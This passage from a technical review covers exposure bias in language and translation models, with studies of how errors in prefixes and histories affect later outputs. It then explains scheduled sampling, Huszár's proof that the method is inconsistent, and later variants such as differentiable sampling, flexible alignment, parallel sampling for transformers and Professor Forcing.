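Distillation removes part of this difficulty, because the student is supposed to learn the teacher's distribution. *DistillLens* (2026) uses the same excess-error formula with the teacher as expert. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) compares a distilled image-and-text model's total error on its own prefixes with its total error on correct ones, and reports a gap that widens with length. This is weaker evidence of compounding than a rise in Arora and colleagues' percentage. If every token carried the same small extra error, the gap between the totals would still widen, but the percentage would stay flat.

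### When the subject is unfamiliar

How often a machine translation system hallucinates can depend heavily on whether its input resembles its training data. In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich (2020) trained a German–English system on medical texts and tested it on medical texts, computing, law, the Koran and subtitles. Bilingual annotators counted a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. They found hallucinations in 33% of translations outside the medical domain and 1% within it. Without label smoothing, a training adjustment that discourages overconfident predictions, the figures were 35% and 2%.

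The system translated "Wir haben ihn gefunden" ("We found him") as "Do not pass it", and a warning against those who deny the truth as "Do not drive or use machines". It apparently began a sentence from a medicine leaflet and then finished it.

To see why, Wang and Sennrich paired each source sentence with its correct translation and with a random medical sentence of the same length, then recorded the probability the system gave to each successive word. Outside the medical domain, the correct translation was clearly more probable only for the first few words. After that, the two were about equally probable, so a system that had started on the wrong sentence could easily continue it. The trend was the same within the medical domain, but there the correct opening was so much more probable that the system seldom started on a wrong sentence.

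Wang and Sennrich then applied minimum risk training, in which the system generates whole translations and learns from their BLEU scores. Outside the medical domain, hallucinations fell from 33% to 26% and BLEU rose from 11.2 to 12.0. On medical text, BLEU hardly changed, from 58.9 to 58.8, so an ordinary test on that text alone would have shown no benefit.

The word-by-word probabilities are better evidence of exposure bias than the drop in hallucinations, because minimum risk training also changes the objective. After the training, the system distinguished the correct translation from the random sentence more clearly at later words too, presumably because it relied more on the source. But nearly four-fifths of the hallucinations remained, and a system that has only medical vocabulary will translate the Koran badly whatever prefix it is given.

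### Errors left in the context

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* extended the prefix swap to recent language models and to a task with one right answer. The model has a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words. At every turn the user names a word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, then tested the model at turn 100. They marked a turn correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

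Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when the history contained no errors, so length alone reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect after a long error-free history, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy.

This is some evidence for Zhang and colleagues' explanation of snowballing, since larger models should cope better with unfamiliar prefixes, but there is no reason to expect them to be less consistent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* compares the effect with in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt. A history full of wrong sums in effect gives the model examples of incorrect addition.

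Qwen3 models with thinking mode on were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not give them the same protection. Reinforcement learning may have taught the thinking models to produce correct results instead of likely continuations. Their chat format also removes the reasoning from earlier turns, which may make each turn more independent. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations. The difficulty of each step also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* used Qwen3 models of the same sizes and found that a written counter, which only required adding 1 each turn, remained accurate where the running total had failed.

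*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) tested whether a model's earlier errors affect its next output even when they are irrelevant to the correct answer. The model copies out a DNA sequence, exchanging A with T and C with G, so each correct letter depends only on the input. The researchers corrupted or repaired some of the letters a model had already written, then had it write the next letter again. Corruption made the next letter less likely to be right, and repair made it more likely, though repair had a smaller effect. Errors across the whole answer had about twice the effect of errors in the last ten letters. Length separately reduced accuracy, but 95% of that reduction had appeared by the 67th letter.

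In unedited answers from more than 50 models to this task and five others, accuracy on later items was about 50% when 15% of earlier items were wrong. The earlier errors did not necessarily cause the later ones, since hard problems produce mistakes both early and late. Amit and colleagues also compared items by position, so one omitted item could make all the later ones count as wrong.

Thinking does not always protect a model from earlier wrong answers. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro questions about geometric shapes after a conversation in which the assistant had already answered the same question wrongly. Accuracy fell by 37% on average, even though Gemini could use up to 2,048 tokens to think. In smaller open models, accuracy fell by 10 to 42% after one wrong answer and by 24 to 62% after five. The models could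 copy the earlier answer because the question was the same, unlike in addition tasks where each turn requires a new total. When seven open models had seen ten wrong answers to a multiple-choice question, at least three-quarters of their mistakes repeated the wrong answer.

In both these conversation studies the researchers planted the errors, and for the multiple-choice questions Nam and colleagues chose them at random. Planting errors allows a controlled comparison, but the result partly reflects how suggestible a model is, because the model might never have made such errors itself. Training on planted errors helped models keep their accuracy when given more planted errors, but did not reliably help them correct their own answers over several attempts.

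### Reasoning traces and agents

Failed attempts at hard problems contain the model's own errors. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) took wrong solutions that Qwen3-4B produced in thinking mode for problems from the 2026 AIME, a school mathematics competition. It cut each solution at ten evenly spaced points and had the model continue 16 times from each. In the paper's examples, the model often succeeded from early cuts, but its success rate then dropped sharply and stayed low. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) cut solutions just before the first error and sampled new continuations. Some reached the right answer, which means unlucky sampling caused the original failure. Others failed again, though their prefixes contained no errors.

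These solutions had all failed, so they are weak evidence of how often an error leads to a wrong answer. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), however, found that large reasoning models often reached the right answer despite a mistake inserted in their reasoning. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) inserted distracting passages into the reasoning of five small models, whose average recovery scores ranged from 61 to 95 out of 100. All five did worst when the distraction came at the beginning. The best model had 1.5 billion parameters and beat one with 8 billion, so training can matter more than size. A model may find it easier to reject a passage that clearly doesn't belong than its own plausible mistake.

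Such tests can mislead if the text still states an answer, because a model that seems to recover from bad reasoning may only be copying that answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) corrupted the reasoning steps shown to models with 3 and 8 billion parameters but kept a final line with the correct answer. Accuracy fell by no more than about 5 percentage points, whereas a wrong final line lowered it by at least 56 points.

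With agents, an error can also persist outside the text. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, examined runs in which an agent filled in a plan by looking up values and saving them. Of the 1,074 runs that agents declared finished, 393 still contained a wrong value that the system had confirmed as saved. The researchers froze runs after such an error, edited the history, and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. They counted how many of the next few unfinished or wrong entries ended up correct.

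With the original history, the new model got 50% of them right. When the researchers replaced the wrong action with a correct one but left the wrong value in the plan, the figure fell to 44%. A truthful note that named the error and gave the right value raised it to 66%, compared with 51% for an uninformative note of the same length. A visible error is a harmful example to imitate, but it can also be the agent's only sign that something needs repair. Changing only the text therefore doesn't fully test an agent's exposure bias, because files and databases are also part of the state. Pakhomov and colleagues took these histories from other models, so they measured how well the new model recovered from their mistakes.

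### Why the measurements disagree

Differences in decoding explain part of the disagreement. Arora and colleagues generated text from the same GPT-2 model using several decoding rules. Changing the rule does not affect the model's perplexity or its error on real prefixes.

| Decoding rule | Excess error | Repeated four-token runs |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 61% | 90% |
| Beam search, 5 candidates | 70% | 81% |
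| Random sampling | 39% | 19% |
| Random sampling, temperature 1.2 | 25% | 16% |
| Sampling from the 100 most probable tokens | 35% | 17% |

A caption in the same paper gives a figure above 70% for greedy decoding. With greedy decoding, GPT-2 repeatedly wrote the same sentence about a naval blockade.

An example from He et al. helps explain the difference. Suppose real strings begin with A or B equally often, while the model begins with A nine times in ten and makes errors only after A. Its EB-C is then 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. He et al. argue that teacher forcing is unlikely to produce such a model, because if it predicts better after B, then B was probably more common in its training data, and it should also begin with B more often. This is a good argument about random sampling, but greedy decoding would always choose A if the model even slightly preferred it, and so can lead a well-trained model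 into text that people hardly ever write. Beam search can do the same. When Wang and Sennrich widened the beam from 1 candidate to 50, hallucinations outside the medical domain rose from 27% to 39%.

Domain mattered more than decoding in that study, since the same system with the same beam went from 1% hallucinations to 33% when the domain changed. Domain may also explain why GPT-2 did so much worse than He and colleagues' models, which were trained on the kind of text they were tested on. The effect of length is harder to judge. Its direct harm levelled off early in the DNA task and almost vanished in the largest models in the running-total task. But a longer output gives the model more chances to make a first serious error, and a test with 60-token prefixes will contain few such errors.

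The task probably matters most. A Wikipedia article can continue in many acceptable ways, and a false date in one sentence doesn't make the next any harder to write fluently. But in a sum, a proof or a booking, one wrong value can make everything that depends on it wrong. The result from He et al. is therefore credible for short, randomly sampled prose on familiar subjects, where exposure bias hardly matters. It doesn't show that exposure bias is harmless in long tasks with a single right answer, where errors in the context harmed the performance of even much larger and newer models.

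## Scheduled sampling: feeding the model some of its own tokens

Researchers measure exposure bias by giving a trained model prefixes that contain errors. Scheduled sampling gives a model such prefixes during training. Bengio and colleagues proposed it for recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and keep a running summary of it. The method needs only the data that teacher forcing already uses, without an expert or a score for the finished output.

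### One coin flip per token

For each training example, the program works through the output from left to right. At position t it does three things:

1. The model computes a distribution over the next token from the input and the prefix so far. The program adds the negative log-probability of the data's token yₜ to the loss.
2. The program takes the model's own guess ŷₜ from the same distribution, either as a random draw or as the most probable token.
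3. It flips a weighted coin. With probability p it appends the true token yₜ to the prefix, and otherwise the guess ŷₜ.

If ỹₜ stands for whichever token the coin selected, the loss for the whole sequence is

−Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, ỹ₁ … ỹₜ₋₁)

This is the teacher-forcing loss with a mixed prefix in place of the correct one. The target is the data's token in both cases.

Suppose the input is a photograph, the correct caption is "a brown dog sleeps", and p is 0.75. One pass might go as follows, with invented probabilities and the end token left out:

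| Prefix | Target | Probability of target | Model's guess | Coin | Token appended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (photograph only) | a | 0.60 | a | true token | a |
| a | brown | 0.10 | dog | model's guess | dog |
| a dog | dog | 0.02 | sleeps | true token | dog |
| a dog dog | sleeps | 0.20 | sleeps | (not needed) | |

The loss is −ln(0.60 × 0.10 × 0.02 × 0.20), or about 8.3, and nearly half of it comes from requiring the model to predict a second "dog". Neither a person nor a well-trained model would be likely to write the last prefix, "a dog dog".

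*Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) points out that scheduled sampling has to process a sequence one token at a time, because each prediction depends on the tokens already chosen. A recurrent network does this anyway, and Bengio and colleagues found training about as fast as before. A transformer, however, can no longer compute every position in one pass during training.

### How fast to withdraw the true tokens

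An untrained model's guesses are close to random, so feeding them back at the start would slow learning. Bengio and colleagues therefore begin with p near 1 and lower it during training. They give three schedules, in which i is the number of model updates so far and k and c are constants the developer chooses. The values of p below use k = 1, c = 0.00007 and a minimum p of 0 for the linear schedule, k = 0.9999 for the exponential schedule and k = 1,000 for the inverse sigmoid schedule.

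| Schedule | Formula | p after 3,000 updates | 7,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | pᵢ = max(p_min, k − c·i) | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Exponential | pᵢ = kⁱ | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Inverse sigmoid | pᵢ = k / (k + exp(i/k)) | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.04 |

The exponential schedule introduces the model's guesses soonest. The inverse sigmoid keeps the prefixes almost entirely correct for the first few thousand updates, then switches quickly to the model's own tokens. Bengio and colleagues used the inverse sigmoid for captioning and parsing and a linear schedule for speech, but did not compare the three schedules on any one task. The language-processing researcher Hal Daumé complained about the missing comparison in his blog post *A Dagger by Any Other Name* (2016), since the choice of schedule was one of only two novelties he found in the method.

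### No gradient through the guess

Training adjusts the parameters using the gradient, which measures how a small change in each parameter would change the loss. In scheduled sampling, the gradient does not pass through the choice of a guess. Once the program has appended "dog", it treats the word as if the data had supplied it. The large loss at the third position therefore changes how the model continues "a dog", but only the loss at the second position makes "dog" less likely there.

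Bengio and colleagues left this gradient for future work. It is awkward to compute for words because a small change in the probabilities usually leaves the chosen word the same but occasionally replaces it with another. *Differentiable Scheduled Sampling for Credit Assignment* (Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2017) replaced the choice with a smooth approximation and reported better results than ordinary scheduled sampling in translation and in finding names in text. The problem is easier when a model's outputs are continuous numbers. *AURAL* (2026), a speech language model, feeds its predictions back in a second pass and lets the gradient flow through them.

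### Captions, parse trees and speech

For captioning, Bengio and colleagues used MSCOCO, a collection of photographs with five human captions each. They trained on 75,000 images and tested on 5,000 others. The model was a recurrent network with 512 units and a vocabulary of 8,857 words, and it received the image as if it were the first word.

| Training | BLEU-4 | METEOR | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|
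| Teacher forcing | 28.8 | 24.2 | 89.5 |
| Scheduled sampling | 30.6 | 24.3 | 92.1 |
| Same schedule, uniformly random words instead of guesses | 29.2 | 24.2 | 90.9 |
| Always the model's own guess (p = 0 throughout) | 11.2 | 15.7 | 49.7 |

Scheduled sampling clearly improved BLEU-4 and CIDEr scores but barely improved METEOR, another measure of overlap with human captions. A single model trained this way nearly matched the BLEU-4 score of an ensemble of ten ordinary models, which was 30.7, but the ensemble scored much higher on CIDEr.

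Google also used scheduled sampling in its entry to the 2015 MSCOCO captioning challenge, and human judges ranked the entry joint first. Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2016) list in *Show and Tell* what each change to their earlier system contributed. Scheduled sampling raised BLEU-4 by up to 1.5 points, out of a total gain of about 8. Using a better image model and reducing the beam search from 20 candidate captions to 3 each added 2 points.

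The parsing task was to turn a sentence into its grammatical tree, written as a string of symbols. Scheduled sampling raised the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted phrases that are correct with the share of correct phrases found, from 86.54 to 88.08. These symbols were much easier to predict than the words of a caption. The parser's perplexity was 1.1, which means it gave the right symbol an average probability of at least 91% after a correct prefix. Even with p at zero, most tokens it fed back to itself would have been correct.

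The speech experiment showed the largest effect. The model labeled each short frame of a recording with one of 180 sound classes, using the audio and its previous label. Bengio and colleagues trained three models for each setting, on 3,696 recordings that averaged 304 frames, and measured the share of wrong labels in two ways.

| p during training | Error given the true previous labels (validation set) | Error when the model decodes alone (test set) |
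|---|---|---|
| 1 throughout (teacher forcing) | 15.0% | 46.0% |
| 0.9 falling to 0.5 | 19.8% | 42.0% |
| 0.5 falling to 0 | 34.1% | 35.0% |
| 0.25 falling to 0 | 34.3% | 34.5% |
| 0 throughout | 34.6% | 35.8% |

A sound usually lasts several frames, so the previous label predicts the next one very well. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the teacher-forced model relied too much on the previous label and paid too little attention to the audio. This resembles the bit-string example, where a model copies the last bit and so preserves its own mistakes. The models trained on their own labels could not rely on them and had to use the audio. Scheduled sampling also makes translation models depend more on the source sentence and less on the prefix, according to *Improving Scheduled Sampling with Elastic Weight Consolidation for Neural Machine Translation* (2021).

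Ranzato and colleagues got mixed results in an early outside test of scheduled sampling against teacher forcing on three tasks. The models always generated the most probable word at each step. Scheduled sampling raised BLEU from 17.74 to 20.12 in German–English translation, but only from 27.8 to 28.16 in captioning. In headline writing, it lowered ROUGE-2, which measures overlap in pairs of words, from 13.01 to 12.18.

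### Why always sampling failed for captions

With p at zero from the start, captioning fell to 11.2 BLEU-4, and the parser often produced strings that were not valid trees. Bengio and colleagues had expected this, because a model that begins with random prefixes has difficulty learning the task. In speech, however, the same setting came within 1.3 points of the best result. *EyeTAG* (2026), a system that estimates where a person is looking from video, shows a similar result to speech. Teacher forcing alone gave a mean error of 36.71°, while training only on the model's own past estimates was just 0.53° worse than a gradual schedule.

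In speech and video, each frame has its own target, which stays correct whatever the model predicted for earlier frames, and the frame contains most of the information needed to predict it. Caption words aren't aligned with the input this way, so after the model generates a few wrong words, the next word in the reference caption may no longer make sense. The model has to predict that word from only the image and its own faulty text.

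Alignment may also explain why another variant failed. Bengio and colleagues tried flipping the coin once per caption instead of once per token, so that each prefix was either wholly correct or wholly the model's own. The results were as poor as with p at zero. When the coin is flipped at every token, true words keep bringing the prefix back towards the reference, so more of the targets still fit. This is a likelier reason than the one they suspect, that consecutive errors grew during the first rounds of training, because a schedule that starts near p = 1 would have produced few captions from the model's own tokens then.

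### How much of the gain is regularisation?

Random changes to a model's inputs can reduce overfitting even if they look nothing like the model's own mistakes. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) showed in *Data Noising as Smoothing in Neural Network Language Models* that adding noise to a language model's input acts much like smoothing in older models based on word counts. Smoothing reserves some probability for word sequences missing from the training data. They found that noising improved both language modelling and translation.

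Bengio and colleagues tested for a regularisation effect in captioning by keeping the schedule but drawing the substitute words uniformly from the vocabulary. Scheduled sampling did better, so they concluded that its gain was more than regularisation. But the random words also raised scores, by 0.4 points in BLEU-4, compared with 1.8 for scheduled sampling, and by 1.4 points in CIDEr, compared with 2.6. Regularisation could therefore account for more than half of the CIDEr gain. The paper does not report how much captioning scores vary between training runs, so differences this small may also be partly chance.

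The comparison has another weakness. A word drawn at random from 8,857 is almost always wrong and usually absurd, whereas the model's guess is sometimes the correct word and often a near miss. The two methods therefore differ in how much they disturb the prefix as well as in where the words come from. Takase and Kiyono (2021), in *Rethinking Perturbations in Encoder-Decoders for Fast Training*, included a closer match, replacing words with others whose internal representations were similar. They trained large transformers to translate English into German and averaged BLEU over seven test sets:

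| Replacement in the output prefix | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 26.88 |
| Uniformly random words | 26.89 |
| Similar words | 26.99 |
| The model's guesses (scheduled sampling) | 26.99 |

Replacing words with similar ones worked exactly as well as replacing them with the model's own guesses, but neither improved the score much. Takase and Kiyono kept p at 0.9 or above, so they tested only a mild form of scheduled sampling. Random words improved the score substantially, to 27.57, only when they also replaced words in the English source. That gain can't come from reducing exposure bias, because the model doesn't generate the source.

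Bengio and colleagues say they cannot tell whether scheduled sampling helped parsing by reducing overfitting or by reducing the mismatch between training and use. Overfitting was a serious problem because they had only 40,000 training sentences, and they report no test with random symbols. Dropout alone raised F1 by 0.46 points, scheduled sampling alone by 1.54, and the two together by 2.14. The combined gain is roughly the sum of the separate gains, which doesn't settle the question because two regularisers can also complement each other.

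The speech results are the best evidence that scheduled sampling does something other than regularise the model. A regulariser should improve predictions on new data of the kind seen in training, yet on new recordings the model's error when given the true previous labels rose from 15.0% to 34.3%, while its error when decoding from its own labels fell. Feeding in random previous labels during training might have had a similar effect, since it too would have forced the model to rely on the audio, but Bengio and colleagues did not try this.

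### What SEARN did that scheduled sampling leaves out

SEARN, the forerunner of scheduled sampling, required much more computation at each step. Daumé, Langford and Marcu (2009), in *Search-based Structured Prediction*, designed it for tasks such as labelling the words of a sentence or recognising handwriting. It starts with a policy that looks up the correct output in the training data and always takes the best next action. Each round then has four steps:

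1. Run the current policy on every training input and record the states it reaches.
2. In each state, try every possible action, let the current policy complete the output, and measure the loss of the result.
3. Train a classifier h′ to choose actions with a low cost, where the cost of an action is its expected loss minus that of the best action in the same state.
4. Form a new policy that uses h′ with probability β at each decision, and the old policy h otherwise: h_new = βh′ + (1 − β)h.

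With each round, the policy uses the correct answers less often. At the end, SEARN removes what remains of the initial policy, which cannot be used on new inputs because it needs the answers.

Daumé and colleagues proved that, with β = 1/T³ and 2T³ ln T rounds, the final policy's loss exceeds that of the initial policy by at most

2T ℓ ln T + (1 + ln T) c_max / T

where ℓ is the average cost of the classifiers' choices and c_max is the expected loss of the worst possible output. For a fixed ℓ, the first term grows only slightly faster than T, compared with T² for behaviour cloning. But a sequence of ten steps would require about 4,600 rounds, each with a new classifier. Daumé and colleagues call these values pessimistic and instead chose β and the number of rounds on held-out data. On the larger of two handwriting sets, SEARN raised the accuracy of a linear classifier from 82.42% to 90.58%.

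Scheduled sampling keeps the gradual shift from correct prefixes to the model's own, which Daumé believes SEARN was the first to use. It replaces the succession of classifiers with one network that keeps learning. It also drops the trial completions, which would take a great deal of computation with a large vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 8,857 words, a ten-word caption would need 88,570 completions each time it was used in training. *SEARNN* (Leblond, Alayrac and colleagues, 2017) later restored the completions for recurrent networks and reduced the computation by trying only a sample of the words.

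Without completions, training cannot determine which word would be best after a mistake. After "a dog", SEARN would probably favor "sleeps" over a second "dog" because it leads to a better caption. Scheduled sampling still trains the model to produce the second "dog", since that is the next word in the data. Ranzato and colleagues trace this fixed target to Data as Demonstrator, a 2015 method for predicting time series. Daumé wrote in *Short Personal History* (2017) that scheduled sampling was essentially that method under a new name.

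A fixed target suits a time series because each moment has one true value. *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (2026) raises the chance of feeding back a prediction to one half over eight passes through the data, but always trains towards the true next state of the simulated reactor. Similarly, Daumé and colleagues note that in labelling tasks where the loss simply counts wrong labels, the best action is always the correct label for the current position, so no search is needed. In ordinary text, however, one missing word can put every later target in the wrong place. DAgger avoids this by asking an expert for a new target. Scheduled sampling keeps its targets fixed, and a later proof showed that this can favour the wrong distribution even with unlimited data.

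## Why scheduled sampling aims at the wrong distribution, and attempts to repair it

Huszár (2015), in *How (Not) to Train Your Generative Model*, used two-token sequences to prove that scheduled sampling is inconsistent, meaning that it need not learn the true distribution even with unlimited data and a large enough model.

### The proof for two tokens

Let P be the true distribution of pairs (x₁, x₂) and Q the model's. If the coin keeps the true first token, the loss is the teacher-forcing loss, which equals the following up to a constant:

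KL(P(x₁) ‖ Q(x₁)) + E[KL(P(x₂ | x₁ = z) ‖ Q(x₂ | x₁ = z))], with z drawn from the data

The first term is zero when the model gives every first token its true probability. The second is zero when the model also predicts the second token correctly after each possible first token.

If the coin replaces the first token with the model's sample, the first term stays the same, since the model predicts x₁ before the coin is flipped. The second term becomes, again up to a constant,

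E[KL(P(x₂) ‖ Q(x₂ | x₁ = z))], with z drawn from the model

The target is still the data's second token, but the model drew z independently of the data's first token. The target therefore follows the unconditional distribution P(x₂) whatever z is, and the model can minimise this term only by ignoring z.

Scheduled sampling weights the two cases by p and 1 − p. Once the model has learned the first token correctly, its best prediction for the second is

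Q(x₂ | x₁ = z) = p · P(x₂ | x₁ = z) + (1 − p) · P(x₂)

This is correct only when p = 1, which is teacher forcing. As p falls to zero, the best model depends less and less on the prefix. Huszár points out that a recurrent network could then reach the optimum by using its memory only to count positions.

Suppose the data contain only the strings "AA" and "BB", equally often, and p is 0.5. Consider 400 times the model predicts what follows an A. In about 200 of them the A came from the data, so the target is A. In the other 200 the model sampled the A, and the data's string was equally often "AA" or "BB", so the target is A 100 times and B 100 times. The target is therefore A in 300 of the 400 cases, and the best model repeats the first letter only 75% of the time. A quarter of its outputs are "AB" or "BA", which never occur in the data. With p = 0, that share rises to half. More data would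 not help, because this model is the one that minimises the loss. A model that always repeated the first letter would incur an infinite loss the first time the data's B followed a sampled A.

The fault disappears if each example includes an input that specifies which letter to write, because the model's sample then matches the first letter in the data and the target is correct. More generally, scheduled sampling does no harm of this kind when the input determines the next token so well that the earlier output adds no information. Labelling the frames of a speech recording comes close to this, whereas many different captions can suit the same photograph. This difference is consistent with Bengio and colleagues' contrasting results with p at zero.

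### Why it could still win a contest

Scheduled sampling contributed to a winning entry in the 2015 captioning challenge even though the method is inconsistent. Huszár guessed that training stopped before it converged, and that this early stopping happened to combine with random restarts, the model's structure and the schedule to produce an improvement.

A later translation experiment fits this guess. Xu, Niu and Carpuat (2019), in *Differentiable Sampling with Flexible Reference Word Order for Neural Machine Translation*, fine-tuned recurrent models with scheduled sampling. When they fixed p at 0.5, BLEU fell by at least 4 points on all three tasks. When they lowered p gradually from 0.91, the models scored about the same as with teacher forcing. In that schedule, p was still 0.48 after 24 checkpoints, the earliest point at which training could stop, so these models may have trained mostly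 on largely correct prefixes.

*Professor Forcing* (Lamb, Goyal et al., 2016) accepts Huszár's proof but argues that the gains in robustness show a problem with teacher forcing. The proof concerns the limit of unlimited data and capacity, and a biased method can do better than an unbiased one when data are scarce. Most regularisers deliberately bias a model, but developers can weaken them as their data grow. The bias in scheduled sampling depends on p, and adding data does not remove it.

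### Huszár's alternative

Huszár traces the bad samples to the choice of divergence. People judge a generative model by whether each of its outputs seems plausible. If they know the true distribution P well, a good model is one whose samples have high probability under P. A model could meet that standard by always producing the single most likely output, so Huszár also rewards variety. Combining the two criteria gives the reverse KL divergence, KL(Q ‖ P), where Q is the model's distribution. It is smallest when Q equals P, which makes it consistent, unlike scheduled sampling.

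In the two-letter example, the model that repeats its first letter 75% of the time has a forward divergence of only 0.29 (in natural logarithms), but its reverse divergence is infinite because it writes strings that P never produces. A model that always writes "AA" has an infinite forward divergence and a reverse divergence of 0.69.

Reverse KL is hard to use with a collection of texts, because nobody knows P's probability for a sentence outside the collection. Huszár suggested adversarial training instead, in which a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell real examples from generated ones, and the model learns to generate examples that the discriminator classifies as real. On-policy distillation later avoided this problem by using a teacher model that can assign a probability to any text.

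### The wrong target in real text

In a translation example from Goyal and colleagues, the reference is "The cat purrs" and the model has written "The dog". Scheduled sampling then trains the model to continue with "purrs". That target comes from a sentence about a cat, just as the B that follows a sampled A comes from a string of Bs.

Xu and colleagues describe the fault as misalignment. Even a correct translation can order its words differently from the reference, for example by putting the time of day first where the reference puts it last. Researchers have tried to repair scheduled sampling by changing the gradient, the alignment, the choice of words to replace or the comparison itself.

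### Sending the error back to its source

Goyal and colleagues' smooth approximation lets the loss at "purrs" make "dog" less likely at the step before. It replaces the chosen word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the network, with a weighted average over the vocabulary:

ē = Σ_y e(y) · exp(α s(y)) / Σ_y′ exp(α s(y′))

Here e(y) is the embedding of word y, s(y) is its score, and α controls how strongly the highest-scoring word dominates the average. When α is large, the average is close to that word's embedding but still changes smoothly with the scores, so the gradient can pass through it.

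In German–English translation, this raised BLEU from 19.11 with teacher forcing to 20.60, while the better version of ordinary scheduled sampling reached 19.85. In finding names in German text, it raised F1 from 53.32 to 56.33, while ordinary scheduled sampling reached 54.83.

The gain in translation disappeared against a stronger baseline. Xu and colleagues used the same German–English collection and, averaging five runs, obtained scores of 27.41 for teacher forcing, 27.47 for scheduled sampling and 27.30 for a version of Goyal and colleagues' method. Even when it works, the method leaves the target unchanged, so a model in the two-letter example would still learn to write B after A.

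### Letting the words line up differently

Xu and colleagues changed the target's position. Their model first samples a whole translation ỹ. For each word yₜ of the reference, the program then considers every position j in the sample and asks how likely the model would have been to write yₜ there:

P(y | x) = Πₜ Σⱼ aₜⱼ · P(yₜ | x, ỹ₁ … ỹⱼ₋₁)

The weights aₜⱼ sum to 1 for each reference word and are larger where the model's internal state resembles that word's embedding. A word that arrives two places late therefore adds little to the loss. The method adds this objective to ordinary teacher forcing and uses no schedule.

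| Training | German–English | English–German | Vietnamese–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 27.41 | 22.64 | 23.59 |
| Scheduled sampling | 27.47 | 22.56 | 23.97 |
| Flexible alignment | 27.94 | 23.30 | 24.60 |

The gains of 0.5 to 1.0 points are small but exceed the variation between runs. They were larger with greedy decoding and narrow beams, which give a model less chance to recover from an early error, and this supports exposure bias as the explanation. But alignment only helps when the model's sentence has the right words in a different order from the reference. It doesn't help if the model's sentence is about a dog and the reference word is "purrs", which wouldn't fit anywhere in that sentence.

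### Two passes for transformers

*Scheduled Sampling for Transformers* (Mihaylova and Martins, 2019) keeps a transformer's training parallel by making two passes. In the first, the model receives the correct text and predicts every position at once. In the second, it trains on a mixture of these predictions and the true tokens.

The mixture differs from what the model would write because each first-pass prediction follows a correct prefix, so two neighbouring guesses may make no sense together. *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* repeats the prediction and mixing steps so that later guesses depend on earlier ones. It proves that with p = 0 and as many passes as tokens, the result is an exact sample from the model. In practice, one pass did about as well as ten. On a small dialogue model, the method ran at 35 training steps per second, compared with 47 for teacher forcing and 0.13 for sequential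 scheduled sampling.

The effect on quality varied by task. In dialogue, the best setting averaged 14.73 BLEU over five runs, against 14.11 for teacher forcing. (The paper's abstract gives a gain of 1.6 points, but these averages differ by only 0.62.) On small images, replacing half of the pixel values improved FID, a measure of distance from real images, from 52.39 to 41.47. In summarisation, a 60-million-parameter model gained 1.9 points of ROUGE-2 with greedy decoding and 0.45 with beam search. A 210-million-parameter model gained 0.2 with greedy decoding but lost 0.6 with beam search. In English–German translation, BLEU fell from 28.74 to 28.57, and tuning did not help. Replacing every token gave much worse results, as Huszár's proof would suggest, with 5.63 BLEU in dialogue and an FID of 98.38 on images.

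Mihaylova and Martins also found little benefit in translation. From German to English, teacher forcing scored 29.62 BLEU, and feeding back averages of likely words scored between 29.25 and 29.58. From Japanese to English, the averages helped slightly, scoring between 19.67 and 20.87, compared with 19.46 for teacher forcing. Feeding back only the most probable word lowered the German–English score to 20.57. When they followed Goyal and colleagues and let the gradient flow through the first pass too, every version did worse than teacher forcing on both language pairs, and the lowest score was 10.62.

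### Choosing which words to replace

Liu, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-Aware Scheduled Sampling for Neural Machine Translation*, noticed that about 70% of a translation model's first-pass predictions were correct, so most replacements changed nothing. They made the choice of replacement depend on the model's confidence. If the model gives a target word a probability between 0.9 and 0.95 after the correct prefix, their method replaces the preceding word with the model's guess. Above 0.95, it uses a random word from the same sentence instead. At lower probabilities, it keeps the correct word.

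For English–German, this scored 28.91 BLEU, against 27.90 for teacher forcing and 28.40 for ordinary scheduled sampling. Results for Chinese–English and English–French were similar. The random words contributed only about 0.1 points. The gain probably did not come from training on the model's own errors, because self-paced learning, which reweights the examples but keeps the prefixes correct, scored 28.85 in the same comparison.

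Liu and colleagues also tested ordinary scheduled sampling on the English–German task used in *Parallel Scheduled Sampling*. It raised a large transformer's BLEU from 28.90 to 29.62, whereas *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* reported a slight drop. Their version fed back averages of words rather than single samples, which disturbs the prefix less, but neither paper isolates the cause of the difference. *Scheduled Sampling Based on Decoding Steps for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) makes p depend on the position in the sentence as well, since errors have more time to build up near the end.

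### Comparing behaviour instead of words

Lamb and colleagues removed the faulty target with a method called Professor Forcing. It runs a recurrent network in two modes, teacher-forced on the correct sequence and free-running on its own output, and records the network's internal states in both. A discriminator learns to identify the mode from these states. The network trains on the ordinary teacher-forcing loss while also learning to make its free-running states indistinguishable from its teacher-forced ones.

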